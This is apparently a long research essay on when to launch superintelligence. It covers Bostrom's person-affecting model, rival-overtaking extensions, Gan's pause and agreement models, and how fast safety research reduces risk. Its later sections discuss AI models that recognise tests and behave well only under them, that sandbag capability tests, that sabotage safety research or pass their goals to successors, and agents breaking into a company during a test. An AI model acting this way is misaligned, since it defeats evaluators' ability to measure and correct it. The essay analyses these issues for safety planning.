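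That conclusion would change if living past about seventy added little to a person's life, a view he calls the "full cup". The young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the old would have little to gain from a successful one. He rejects this view because much of what makes old age hard is poor health, which the treatments would cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

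### Should only people alive today count?

Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on his numbers. He had planned a second analysis of how to minimise existential risk for the sake of all future generations, but left it out because the paper was already long. In the online discussion, he says he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. The paper also doesn't support any particular policy on its own, partly because nobody controls the launch date and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

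Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the discussion took place, thinks these caveats are too weak. He argues that if only people alive today matter, and only AI can give them very long lives, it follows almost automatically that humanity should take enormous gambles. He also objects that the paper sometimes omits the "if", for instance when it calls surgery the appropriate analogy for superintelligence without adding that this depends on a moral view. The worked example supports his first point, since changing only the goal shortens the delay from 64 years to nine.

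The model gives extinction no special weight. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk p can also stand for the share of the population expected to die at the launch. In the model, a 32% chance that everyone dies is therefore just as bad as the certain death of 32% of people while everyone else lives for centuries. In the second case, humanity would recover and its descendants could have a long future. Anyone who thinks the first case is worse cares about something besides the remaining years of people now alive.

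Habryka also applies the same reasoning to earlier generations. He thinks it would have justified risking everything on a tiny chance of immortality and would probably have led to extinction long ago. The formula supports this if a generation has 40 years left on average and waiting would not improve the odds. A 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years, so by the formula they should accept a 95% risk of killing everyone. With the same utility function as before and no discounting, the highest acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 93%.

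Bostrom and Habryka disagree about how well the person-affecting view describes real decisions. Habryka points to nuclear waste and climate change, where governments plan many decades ahead. Bostrom replies that governments spend far more on their current citizens and often leave large debts to later ones. He thinks they act more like they are benefiting existing citizens than treating all possible future people equally. Both can be right, because a government can care much less about future people than about present ones and still regard extinction as far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Another reader cited a survey in which people asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

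Jan Kulveit, another participant, objects that even existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. They may want their children to be happy, the world not to end, or the world to remain one they understand. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. His reply doesn't cover the wish for the world not to end, which he says belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he set aside.

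Other readers worry about outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever. The model treats every failure as immediate death. If failure were as bad as success is good, the threshold in the example would halve to 16% and the delay would rise from 8.8 years to 22. The delay could also be too long if p is set to the chance of building an AI with the wrong goals. Bostrom stresses that p is the risk of human extinction, and such an AI might not kill everyone, so the chance of building one could be higher than p.

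Few people hold a purely person-affecting view, so it matters how quickly the answer changes when future generations get some weight. One reader recalculated Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. With a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, it rose from 8.8 years to about 22, which halved the risk at launch to 16% and raised humanity's chance of a good outcome from 68% to 82%. A small sacrifice allows a much longer delay because life expectancy changes slowly around the best launch date. In the second example, launching today and waiting 21 years both give people about 700 more years on average, compared with a maximum of 774.

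## How should the chance that a less careful developer goes first be counted?

Binder's decision-maker can wait as long as it likes, but if a real developer waits, a less careful one may cross first. This is a standard objection to slowing AI down. How much it should shorten a delay depends on the overtaking rate β, which is the yearly rate at which another developer would cross first, and on the probability q that this rival's crossing would cause an existential catastrophe.

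### Adding a rival to Binder's model

The following extension is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose the careful developer plans to cross at time t. A background catastrophe could happen before then, at rate δ, or a rival could cross, at rate β. The chance that neither happens is exp(−(δ + β)t). If the rival crosses at an earlier time s, humanity survives with probability 1 − q. The chance of a good outcome is therefore

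W(t) = exp(−(δ + β)t) · (1 − p(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ β · exp(−(δ + β)s) · (1 − q(s)) ds

Differentiating gives

W′(t) = exp(−(δ + β)t) · [−p′ − (δ + β)(1 − p) + β(1 − q)]

The terms in β combine to −β(q − p), so waiting stops paying when

−p′ = δ(1 − p) + β(q − p)

The left side is the yearly fall in the careful developer's own risk. The first term on the right is the background hazard from Binder's model, and the second is the rate of losing the race multiplied by the rival's excess risk. Losing the race is therefore much less bad than a background catastrophe. If the careful developer's launch would carry a 40% risk and the rival's 50%, losing adds 10 percentage points of risk. If the rival is safer, the second term is negative, and the possibility of losing is a reason to wait longer.

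If q is constant and preparation lowers p at rate r, the threshold risk and the delay are

p* = (δ + βq) / (r + δ + β)

t* = (1/r) · ln(p0/p*)

Take p0 and q both at 50%, with the base case's r of 10% and δ of 0.1%.

| Overtaking rate β per year | Threshold risk | Best delay in years | Chance the rival goes first | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 39.2 | 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 5.4% | 22.2 | 20% | 84% |
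| 5% | 17% | 10.7 | 41% | 69% |
| 10% | 25% | 6.8 | 49% | 62% |
| 20% | 34% | 4.0 | 55% | 57% |
| 50% | 42% | 1.8 | 59% | 53% |
| 100% | 46% | 0.9 | 61% | 52% |

Even a 1% overtaking rate shortens the best delay by 17 years. At 20%, the best delay falls from about 39 years to about four, and the careful developer is overtaken more often than not even if it follows the best plan. Making the transition immediately would still be a mistake, since it gives only a 50% chance of a good outcome.

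A rival also brings the best delays under the two moral views closer together. In the earlier example, the best delay was 64 years for humanity's survival and 8.8 years for people alive today. Adding a rival with a constant 50% risk and a β of 20% reduces these to 4.3 and 2.1 years.

### When the rival becomes safer too

The table assumes that the rival learns nothing while the careful developer prepares. If the rival's risk always equals the careful developer's, q − p is zero and β drops out of the condition. The best delay is then 39 years, however likely the rival is to go first. The two risks could be equal if the careful developer published its safety methods and the rival used them.

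The result changes quickly if the rival adopts only some of the methods. If β is 20% and the rival's risk is always 20% higher than the careful developer's (60% against 50%, then 30% against 25%), the delay shortens from 39 years to 34. If the rival's risk is always 50% higher, the delay is zero. The rival's excess risk then offsets each year's gain from preparation, and the background hazard makes it better to cross at once.

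The formula also treats a successful crossing as equally good whoever makes it. Someone who thinks a rival's success would be worth only 80% as much, perhaps because a dictatorship would control the result, can include that loss in q. A 50% risk of catastrophe then counts as 60%, and the four-year delay in the table falls to just over two years.

### How far behind are the rivals?

No one has measured β directly, but researchers have measured the lag between leading AI models and their followers, mostly by comparing closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its previous estimate was three months.

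Both figures use an index that combines many benchmark results, and its scores don't convert easily into months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Scores for individual models are also imprecise. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly less than the closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, but each score has an uncertainty range of more than 10 points.

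Other tests mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of assembling furniture from pictures. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that two recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. It adds that outside companies often run the open models in private tests and may degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the gap.

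Kimi K3, a later open model, did better than one of the two models in AISI's comparison. But it was far behind the leading US models in a joint British and American test of offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Many of the best open models are Chinese, but the open-weight lag doesn't measure how far China is behind the US. Chinese companies also keep some models closed, and these comparisons leave out every country's unreleased models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months. This estimate is the group's judgement, though it is close to the measured lags.

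A single American company has much closer rivals. In Epoch AI's data, the best models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between February and April 2026 were within about three points of one another. A company that stops alone could lose its place to a domestic competitor long before a Chinese one catches up, so β is much higher for that company than for a government that can stop all its companies together.

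### Why a lag is not an overtaking rate

A follower that stays exactly six months behind will never overtake, so β can be zero even when there is a follower. β depends on how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader slowed down or stopped, whether it would keep going without a leader to copy, and whether it would then launch a dangerous system. A government that could cross may also decide to wait.

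A constant β also makes losing the race as likely in the first week as in any later one. If the leader halts with a six-month lead, the rival almost certainly won't go first in the first week, but the danger may rise sharply later. The next table compares a constant β with a rival that crosses on a known date, using the same 50% risks as before.

| Average time until the rival crosses | Best delay with constant β | Chance of a good outcome | Best delay with a known date | Chance of a good outcome |
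|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 months | 52% | Just under 1 year | 55% |
| 2 years | 1.8 years | 53% | Just under 2 years | 59% |
| 5 years | 4.0 years | 57% | Just under 5 years | 69% |

With these inputs, a constant β gives roughly the right delay but understates the benefit of waiting. A developer that could tell when its rival was about to launch would use nearly all of its lead for safety work and then launch. That would require good intelligence about the rival and a system ready to launch at short notice.

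The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If China launched as soon as it caught up, this would match the first row, with an average β of 100% a year. If it launched several years after catching up, β would be closer to 20%, and we can't tell from the lag evidence which of these would happen.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

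A country four to eight months behind would need a year to catch up even with a rival that had stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains this with a model in which the follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it closes the last part of the gap mostly through its own slower research.

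In the simplest version, let a be the speed of the follower's own research, c the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and G the gap when the leader halts. The gap shrinks at the rate a + cG, and the time to close it is

T = (1/c) · ln(1 + cG/a)

Before the halt, a follower that was keeping pace was G/(a + cG) months behind. If that lag was six months and catching up takes 12, c is about 13% a month by the two equations. As a share of the original gap, the follower's speed starts at about 17% a month, falls to 10% when half the gap is left, and ends at just over 3%.

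Gan's full model adds growing computing power and AI that speeds up research. He takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project, so his model isn't evidence for either. Given those inputs, the model implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. Nobody has measured this share directly, and the estimate is sensitive to the assumed lag. In the simple version, a 12-month catch-up implies a share of 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight.

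In the model, the catch-up time also gets shorter the longer both countries pause. Gan assumes that each keeps adding computing power during the pause, with the leader's doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work after one year would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one that resumed after two years would need 5.7 months, even though the gap in capability hadn't changed. The overtaking rate would therefore rise during a long pause, which a constant β would not capture.

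A follower can overtake a paused leader and still not cross first. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader waits for three years while the follower works at full speed and passes it. The leader then restarts with far more computing power and still becomes the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts, at month 39.6. If only building such AI counts as the crossing, β is zero throughout the three-year pause. But the follower's temporary lead could still matter, for instance if the follower used it to attack the leader or force it to stop.

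The leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's calibration, the leader keeps its lead as long as it spends at least 0.86% of its computing power on making AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. But staying barely ahead is still dangerous, because the follower can cause a catastrophe before it finishes. Near this minimum, the overall risk is 72%, mostly from the follower, compared with 80% in a full-speed race. The simple formula leaves out this danger, which belongs in δ.

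Governments could reduce β by making it harder for followers to catch up. Gan calculates that halving the rate of copying, for example through better security, would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and that cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. Anthropic, which would benefit from weaker competition, claims that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop others from evading chip export controls and copying from their models.

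### Does going first remove the rival's risk?

The argument for hurrying assumes that whoever launches first prevents everyone else from launching a dangerous system. Otherwise a careful developer gains little by going first, because a less careful rival launches anyway. If the rival's later launch carries the same risk whoever went first, that risk lowers the chance of survival by the same proportion whenever the careful developer launches, so β gives no reason to hurry.

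In Gan's model, the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research while the follower races. The benefit of the pause depends heavily on whether the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If it does, the pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the follower's programme continues to completion, the pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. Gan describes the first case as a substantive assumption, not a result. The winner might have to disable the rival's data centres or persuade the rival to use the winner's safer system, and the model doesn't show that the winner could do either.

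Some forms of restraint can also backfire. Gan considers a monthly limit on the leader's risk, which slows development mainly in its final, most dangerous stage. This lowers the risk from the leader's own programme, considered alone, from 75% to 65%. But it also lets the follower nearly catch up at a high level of capability, and the overall risk rises from 80% to 97%. The early 12-month pause works much better because the leader builds up safety knowledge before either country reaches the dangerous levels. All these percentages depend on the 75% scenario described earlier.

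### Can an agreement keep β low?

If two countries stop and each can verify that the other has stopped, β is close to zero while the agreement lasts. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% risk, hardly better than the 29% when only the leader pauses. But a joint pause can continue, and after 24 months the risk is 7%, whereas a leader that pauses alone loses its lead after 12 months. These figures again assume that the first to finish ends the danger from both.

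The difficulty is that a country may cheat. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond. A country that is caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Inspectors can deter cheating without being nearly certain of catching it, but at this detection rate a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

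As computing power grows, inspectors have less time to detect a cheating country before it catches up, so they must search more intensively. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start of the pause and 1.80 after two years. Each country gains only 1.5 by complying rather than racing, so after month 18.9 neither is willing to pay for the monitoring. The agreement can last until at least month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but it can't start if monitoring costs twice as much. If both countries committed to equal safety research, the agreement would last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9, because compliance would be safer and more valuable.

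The warning time shortens because Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing, but the date of 18.9 months depends on payoffs and monitoring costs that he chose for illustration. He acknowledges that no evidence guides two of the main values. When he replaces the illustrative risks with those of his own 75% scenario, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheat win than restart it, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The result also depends on how similar the countries are. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost no agreement could start.

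### When racing creates the risk

The careful developer's own decisions can change p, q and β, which the formula treats as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can each gain speed by giving up safety. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and its safety level determines the chance of disaster. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. So can better information about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind has a reason to give up safety for speed.

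Suppose the careful developer's hurry leads its rival to cut corners too, raising q from 50% to 60%. With β at 20%, the best delay falls from four years to just over two. If the careful developer responds by hurrying more, the rival may cut more corners. Each step looks reasonable as a response to the last, but both developers would be safer if neither had started hurrying.

Restraint can spread in the same way. The AI Futures Project suggests that China might also slow down if the United States did, because it too wants AI development to be safe. If the careful developer's restraint lowered β from 20% to 5%, its best delay would rise from four years to nearly 11. A rival that didn't want to slow down would still have less to copy. The AI Futures Project also warns that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments. Racing ahead could therefore give China the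 same capabilities almost at once, while slower progress with better security might increase the American lead.

Bostrom points to effects in the other direction. A pause could push development underground or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries, which would raise both β and q. If a pause exempted national security, the work could move to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research. Campaigning for a pause could also draw governments' attention to the strategic value of AI and intensify the competition. No source measures the size of these effects or of reciprocal restraint, so it is uncertain even whether a given pause would raise or lower β.

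Most proposed AI safety rules would hardly affect the race, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect it by perhaps 1–2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing power. It adds that most people who want to stop AI progress entirely want a joint pause under a treaty. On this view, the worry about being overtaken applies mainly to long unilateral pauses.

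### "Others are worse"

Every developer has a motive to believe that its rivals are more dangerous. Suppose two developers each have a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, and each estimates β at 20%. If they recognise that they are equally careful and improving together, each should be willing to wait 39 years. If each wrongly thinks the other has a constant 75% risk, each would conclude that it shouldn't wait, and both would launch at a 50% risk.

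Anthropic's change to its safety policy in February 2026 shows how this reasoning can affect a commitment. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The overtaking formula gives some support to this change. If Anthropic's competitors are less careful, a pause that lets them go first could raise the total risk. Having no lead makes β high, but q may still be no greater than p. If the competitors are just as safe, losing the lead to them doesn't reduce the chance of survival. A company that applies this exception has to judge its competitors' safety as well as its own, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that it should continue.

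The exception also works badly as a general rule. The leading American companies were so close together in early 2026 that few could claim a significant lead. If all of them adopted the same condition, none would have to pause, even if they would all prefer a collective pause to a race. A promise to pause if the others do would address the fear of losing the race without requiring any company to be ahead.

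## How fast does safety research lower the risk?

The benefit of waiting depends on r, the rate at which preparation lowers the transition risk, and so far nearly every value of r has been an assumption. Binder chose 10% a year to illustrate his model. McAleese guessed that a year of safety research would cut a 50% risk by one percentage point, which makes r about 2% at first. Bostrom calculates the best delay for a wide range of rates without committing to any of them, and describes some as "perhaps unrealistically extreme".

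Gan's rate is much higher. In his main scenario, each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, or about 64% over a year. As a continuous rate, this is 103% a year, ten times the base case. Of the four, only Gan derives his rate from someone else's estimate of what a safety policy would achieve.

### How Gan arrives at 8.3% a month

Gan treats safety research as building a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard of every later model by exp(−S). If knowledge grows by σ a month, t months of research multiply that hazard by exp(−σt).

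To find σ, he uses the AI Futures Project scenario described earlier, in which the period from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts carries a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The chance falls to about 40% under a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors estimate how much risk each company's plans create and the government sets a limit.

Gan models the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the period. During the pause, the lab uses its usual 5% of computing power for safety research, and its total computing power doesn't grow. Development then continues exactly as it would have at full speed.

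The next step is to convert the probabilities to cumulative hazards. A 75% chance corresponds to −ln(0.25), or 1.386, and a 40% chance to −ln(0.6), or 0.511. The lab's existing model also creates some hazard during the pause, starting at 0.00235 a month and falling as knowledge grows. The monthly rate σ therefore has to satisfy

0.00235 · (1 − exp(−12σ))/σ + 1.386 · exp(−12σ) = 0.511

The first term is the hazard during the pause and the second is the hazard afterwards. The solution is σ = 0.0861, for which the pause adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard but reduces the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. At this rate, safety research halves the hazard every eight months.

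### A 47% fall in probability and a 64% fall in hazard

A fall from 75% to 40% reduces the probability of catastrophe by 47%, but in Gan's calculation, research must remove 64% of the later hazard to achieve it. The percentages differ because a catastrophe can happen only once. At a cumulative hazard of 1.386, many possible futures contain more than one event that would be fatal on its own, so preventing one doesn't save humanity if another follows.

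Binder's formula applies the rate of safety progress, r, to the probability, so a fall from 75% to 40% in a year gives r = ln(75/40), or 63%. Applying the rate to the hazard instead gives 103%. Both rates are fitted to the same fall, so the two methods give the same probability after the first year but different probabilities after that.

| Years of research | Risk if the probability falls by 47% a year | Risk if the hazard falls by 64% a year |
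|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 40% | 39% |
| 2 | 21% | 16% |
| 3 | 11% | 6% |

The last column leaves out the hazard during the wait, which is why it shows 39% after one year instead of 40%.

When the starting risk is low, probability and hazard are almost the same. Removing 64% of the hazard lowers a 10% risk to 3.7%, a 63% fall in probability. Applying the example to the base case's 10% risk therefore requires deciding whether research reduces the hazard or the probability by a fixed proportion. The value of r is 103% if it is the hazard and 63% if it is the probability. The AI Futures Project's example gives only one starting risk, so it can't be used to determine which is correct.

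### What the original estimate covers

The AI Futures Project offers its 75% and 40% figures "for the sake of example", as conclusions that imaginary assessors might reach, and gives no calculation for them. It first explains that it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how hard alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) will be.

The example doesn't include a 12-month pause either. The regime has to keep the United States ahead of China, and the group estimates that China would need one year to catch up, so 12 months is a natural choice for Gan. However, he acknowledges that treating the regime as a pause is his own assumption.

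A calculation by the AI Futures Project suggests a shorter delay than the one in Gan's version. It finds that with three leading companies, a total risk of 40% means that each incurs roughly 1% a month. At that rate, the three companies would accumulate the corresponding hazard of 0.511 in 17 months, close to the 18 months that full-speed development takes. In Gan's version the period lasts 30 months, so the average would be 0.57% a month for each company. The 1% is rounded, so this is weak evidence. But if the regime added little time, most of the reduction in risk would have to come from something other than extra months of research.

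Several of the AI Futures Project's reasons for favouring the regime don't depend on extra research time. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor would have an incentive to withdraw the model until the problem was fixed. Companies would also have more reason to choose safer but costlier designs, to pay for monitoring and to decide in advance who can shut a model down. Such measures could lower the risk as soon as a company adopted them. In a timing model, they reduce the starting risk p0, but they aren't evidence of how much another year of research would achieve.

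The group also warns that the regime would reward companies for keeping near-term risk low and might not encourage enough long-term alignment research. Yet in Gan's calculation, the entire improvement comes from knowledge that protects all later models, which is what long-term research is supposed to provide.

The next table shows how much r changes under other readings of the example. It applies r to the hazard and ignores the small hazard of waiting.

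| Reading of the example | Implied yearly r |
|---|---|
| 12 months of research lower the risk from 75% to 40% | 100% |
| 6 months of research do the same | 200% |
| Safer practices remove 30% of the hazard at once, and 12 months of research do the rest | 64% |
| 12 months of research lower the risk only to 50% | 69% |
| 12 months of research lower the risk to 30% | 136% |

The timing of the pause matters too. Gan puts the extra year at the start, but the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most useful near the end, when development is more dangerous and smarter AI can help with safety research. If the 40% depends on the extra time coming late, a year at the start would achieve less than he calculates.

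The estimate is also higher because he holds computing power constant during this pause. If computing power were growing, an early pause would remove some of the hazard in his model even if safety research achieved nothing, so research would account for less of the reduction.

Gan doesn't present 8.3% as a real-world estimate. He tests productivities from one-tenth to twice the fitted value, which correspond to yearly rates of about 10% to 207%. The bottom of this range is the same as the base case.

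He also compares ten versions of his assumptions about how safety research works. In some, research becomes more productive as AI improves. Depending on the version, a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research lowers the risk from 75% to between 54% and 7%, removing between 44% and 95% of the hazard. Part of the reduction comes from the extra computing power for safety and from faster development after the pause.

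### Other judgments about extra time

Gan reports that Dario Amodei, who wants to give safety work another year or two, also thinks researchers can achieve much more with current models than with earlier ones. This is a reason to expect r to be higher than in the past, but it doesn't give a value. Two extra years would lower a 75% risk to 16% at Gan's rate and to 61% at the base case's rate of 10%.

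The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a longer delay, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan, so it must think ten years of preparation are worthwhile. We can infer very little about r from that, because someone could recommend the plan whether they thought r was tiny or large. With a starting risk of 75% and a background hazard of 0.1%, Binder's model favours waiting ten years over crossing at once even if r is only 0.04%. For ten years to be the best possible delay, r would have to be about 61%.

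A supplement to the scenario covers what a responsible company could do with a lead of only one to twelve months. According to an online summary, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the company should spend most of its lead on safety, but a takeover by misaligned AI would still be "arguably the most likely outcome".

This is broadly compatible with Gan's rate. If the risk starts at 75% and the hazard halves every eight months, the risk stays above 50% for any pause shorter than eight months. But the supplement isn't independent support, since it belongs to a scenario by the same group whose example Gan used, and it carries a warning that it is a very rough draft.

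Surveys of experts could provide a broader set of judgments, but they usually cover the level of risk. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. These numbers can inform p0, but they don't show how much respondents think an extra year would lower the risk.

To infer r, a survey would have to ask each person for two conditional estimates, such as the risk if superintelligence launches in 2030 and the risk if governments delay the same launch until 2032. Answers of 20% and 15% would give an r of ln(20/15)/2, or 14% a year. Comparing surveys from different years can't replace the second question, because the average answer could fall without any safety progress if respondents changed their minds about how dangerous AI had been all along, or if the survey reached different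 people.

### Why the rate may change over time

A single value of r also can't represent changes in the speed of progress. Bostrom expects moderate progress before researchers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of somewhat slower progress. Progress would then return to roughly its earlier moderate rate for several years. Eventually the remaining problems would require fundamental research, and progress would become very slow.

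An average rate therefore depends on the period it covers. Suppose the risk halves in the first three months, falls by another 30% over the following year, and then by 5% a year. The average r is 84% over the first 15 months but 15% over the first ten years. For the same research programme, a rate near Gan's could be right for one year and a rate near Binder's for a decade.

This makes it risky to extrapolate from a good first year. If research kept removing 64% of the hazard every year, five years would reduce a 75% risk to 0.8%. Nothing in the AI Futures Project's example supports assuming that rate would last five years.

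Gan's rate also applies only after AI has fully automated software engineering. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for that milestone, with substantial uncertainty. The roadmap in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* likewise assumes that AI won't greatly accelerate safety research until it has made AI research about three times faster. If a delay begins before these points, r could be much lower, at least in the early years.

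Under the roadmap, a company would normally pause once its AI could take over both AI development and safety research. The later the pause begins, the more the AI can help. The summary's writer finds the roadmap's explanation for stopping at exactly this level "pretty fuzzy". People also have to check that the AI's safety research is correct, which limits the benefit of a smarter AI. If checking takes most of the time, a more capable AI wouldn't speed up trustworthy research by much.

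### Why nobody has measured r

Gan states that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard. The main obstacle is that r compares the risk of launching superintelligence now with the risk of launching it later, and the launch can happen only once. To observe r directly, researchers would have to launch superintelligence many times today and many times after another year of safety work, then compare how often each group of launches ended in catastrophe.

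Even if this were possible, they would need about 100 launches to tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk with less than a one-in-ten chance of error either way. Telling a 10% risk from a 9% risk, a difference of roughly one year's progress in the base case, would take about 7,000.

Other industries can learn from experience. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Aircraft fly so often that accident records would soon show if this standard were badly wrong. With superintelligence, the first failure could be irrecoverable, so assessors have to predict the risk before each step.

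Several companies have given internal information to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for its *Frontier Risk Report*, but according to the AI Futures Project, the report doesn't estimate the risk quantitatively. Under the regime the AI Futures Project proposes, several assessors with access to each company would give estimates, and the regulator would take a weighted average. Repeating this every year would show a trend. It would be much better informed than today's guesses, though still a series of judgments.

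### What safety tests can reveal

Researchers can test AI systems before launch, for instance by recording how often a model misbehaves or how long outsiders take to break its safeguards. Bostrom distinguishes two benefits of safety work that readers of such results can easily confuse. Safety work can make a system safer, which lowers the risk of a particular launch, and it can tell people how safe the system already is, which doesn't change that risk.

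In his model of testing, the decision-maker begins with seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and considers them equally likely, so the initial estimate is their average, 50%. The chance that the system fails a test equals its true risk. If the system is tested once before any safety work, a pass lowers the estimate to about 20% and a failure raises it to about 80%, but neither result changes the true risk.

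A record of estimates in which the risk fell from 50% to 20% would look like very fast safety progress, even though r was zero. The test is still useful, because the decision-maker can launch sooner after a pass and wait longer after a failure. But this benefit comes from choosing the date in response to evidence, which a constant r can't represent. Bostrom also assumes that his tests can usually identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

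Test results are even harder to interpret if the system can tell when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises half of the tests it would otherwise fail, and behaves well in those. A pass should then lower the estimate only from 50% to 40%. If the system recognised every test, a pass would provide no evidence.

This can also create a false trend. If one model fails 50% of its tests and its successor fails 25%, the successor may be twice as safe, or it may be just as dangerous but pass half of the tests it would have failed because it detects that they are tests.

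Developers can cause similar problems themselves. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers disclose whether they have trained their models to appear safer than they are, which could improve test results without reducing the danger. The group also worries that companies might make their AI underperform on capability tests to avoid stricter rules, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks.

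### Fewer failures per task, more risk overall

Even if the tests are accurate and models fail less often, the total risk can rise if people use the models for more tasks or more important ones.

Imagine that AI systems carry out 1,000 consequential tasks a month, such as changing a data centre's security settings. They fail dangerously once per 1,000 tasks, and one in 1,000 of these failures leads to a catastrophe. On average there is one dangerous failure a month, so the monthly hazard is 0.1%.

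| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential tasks per month | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Dangerous failures per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Dangerous failures per month | 1 | 1.5 |
| Monthly hazard | 0.10% | 0.15% |

The hazard has gone up by half, because the number of tasks has tripled while the failure rate has halved. The failure rate alone would suggest an r of 69% a year. If the newer systems are also more capable, and each failure is twice as likely to lead to catastrophe, the hazard is 0.30%, three times the original level. With three times as many tasks, the failure rate would have to fall by two-thirds to keep the hazard constant, even if each failure were no more dangerous than before.

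In this example the hazard comes from systems already in use, so a timing model would count it in δ. A similar problem affects the launch of superintelligence. If developers respond to better safety results by launching a more powerful system or giving the system more authority, the launch may be no safer than originally planned.

In Gan's full-speed scenario, the lab does safety research throughout. By the end of the 18 months, its knowledge has cut the final model's hazard by 79%, to 1.20 a month from the 5.6 it would otherwise have been. That is still about 255 times the starting hazard of 0.0047 a month, because the models have become much more capable.

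The 79% figure comes from comparing the same model with and without the research. Estimating r requires this comparison because r measures how much safer a given transition becomes. We therefore can't conclude from the rising hazard that the research has failed, or from the falling failure rate in the earlier example that the transition has become safer.

Counts of failures also don't measure their severity. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* says that both the frequency and the severity of misalignment matter, and it ranks AI systems from those that scheme against their developers, through those with less serious misalignment, to those that follow instructions as intended and accept correction. A model that makes many careless mistakes could be less dangerous than one that behaves well until it has a chance to escape control.

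Reports of real incidents have a further weakness, since the number reported depends on how closely people look. The AI Futures Project wants companies to share details of cases like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Better monitoring would reveal more such cases even if the agents had not become more dangerous.

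Safety progress on today's models may also not carry over to later ones. In Gan's main scenario, where knowledge keeps its full value as AI advances, a lab that paused immediately and moved its computing power from capabilities to safety would need 17.2 months to keep later hazards below his limit. In a version where early research is less productive and its lessons fade, the same lab would need 35.5 months. Tests on current models can't show which version is more accurate, because the later models don't exist yet.

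Safety progress is also harder to measure when AI systems do the research. The AI Futures Project warns that a capable enough AI could sabotage the research or give its successors its own goals. A lab might then see its AI solve more and more safety problems while the next model became less trustworthy. The number of solved problems would be good evidence of progress only if people could check the solutions or had another reason to trust the AI that produced them.

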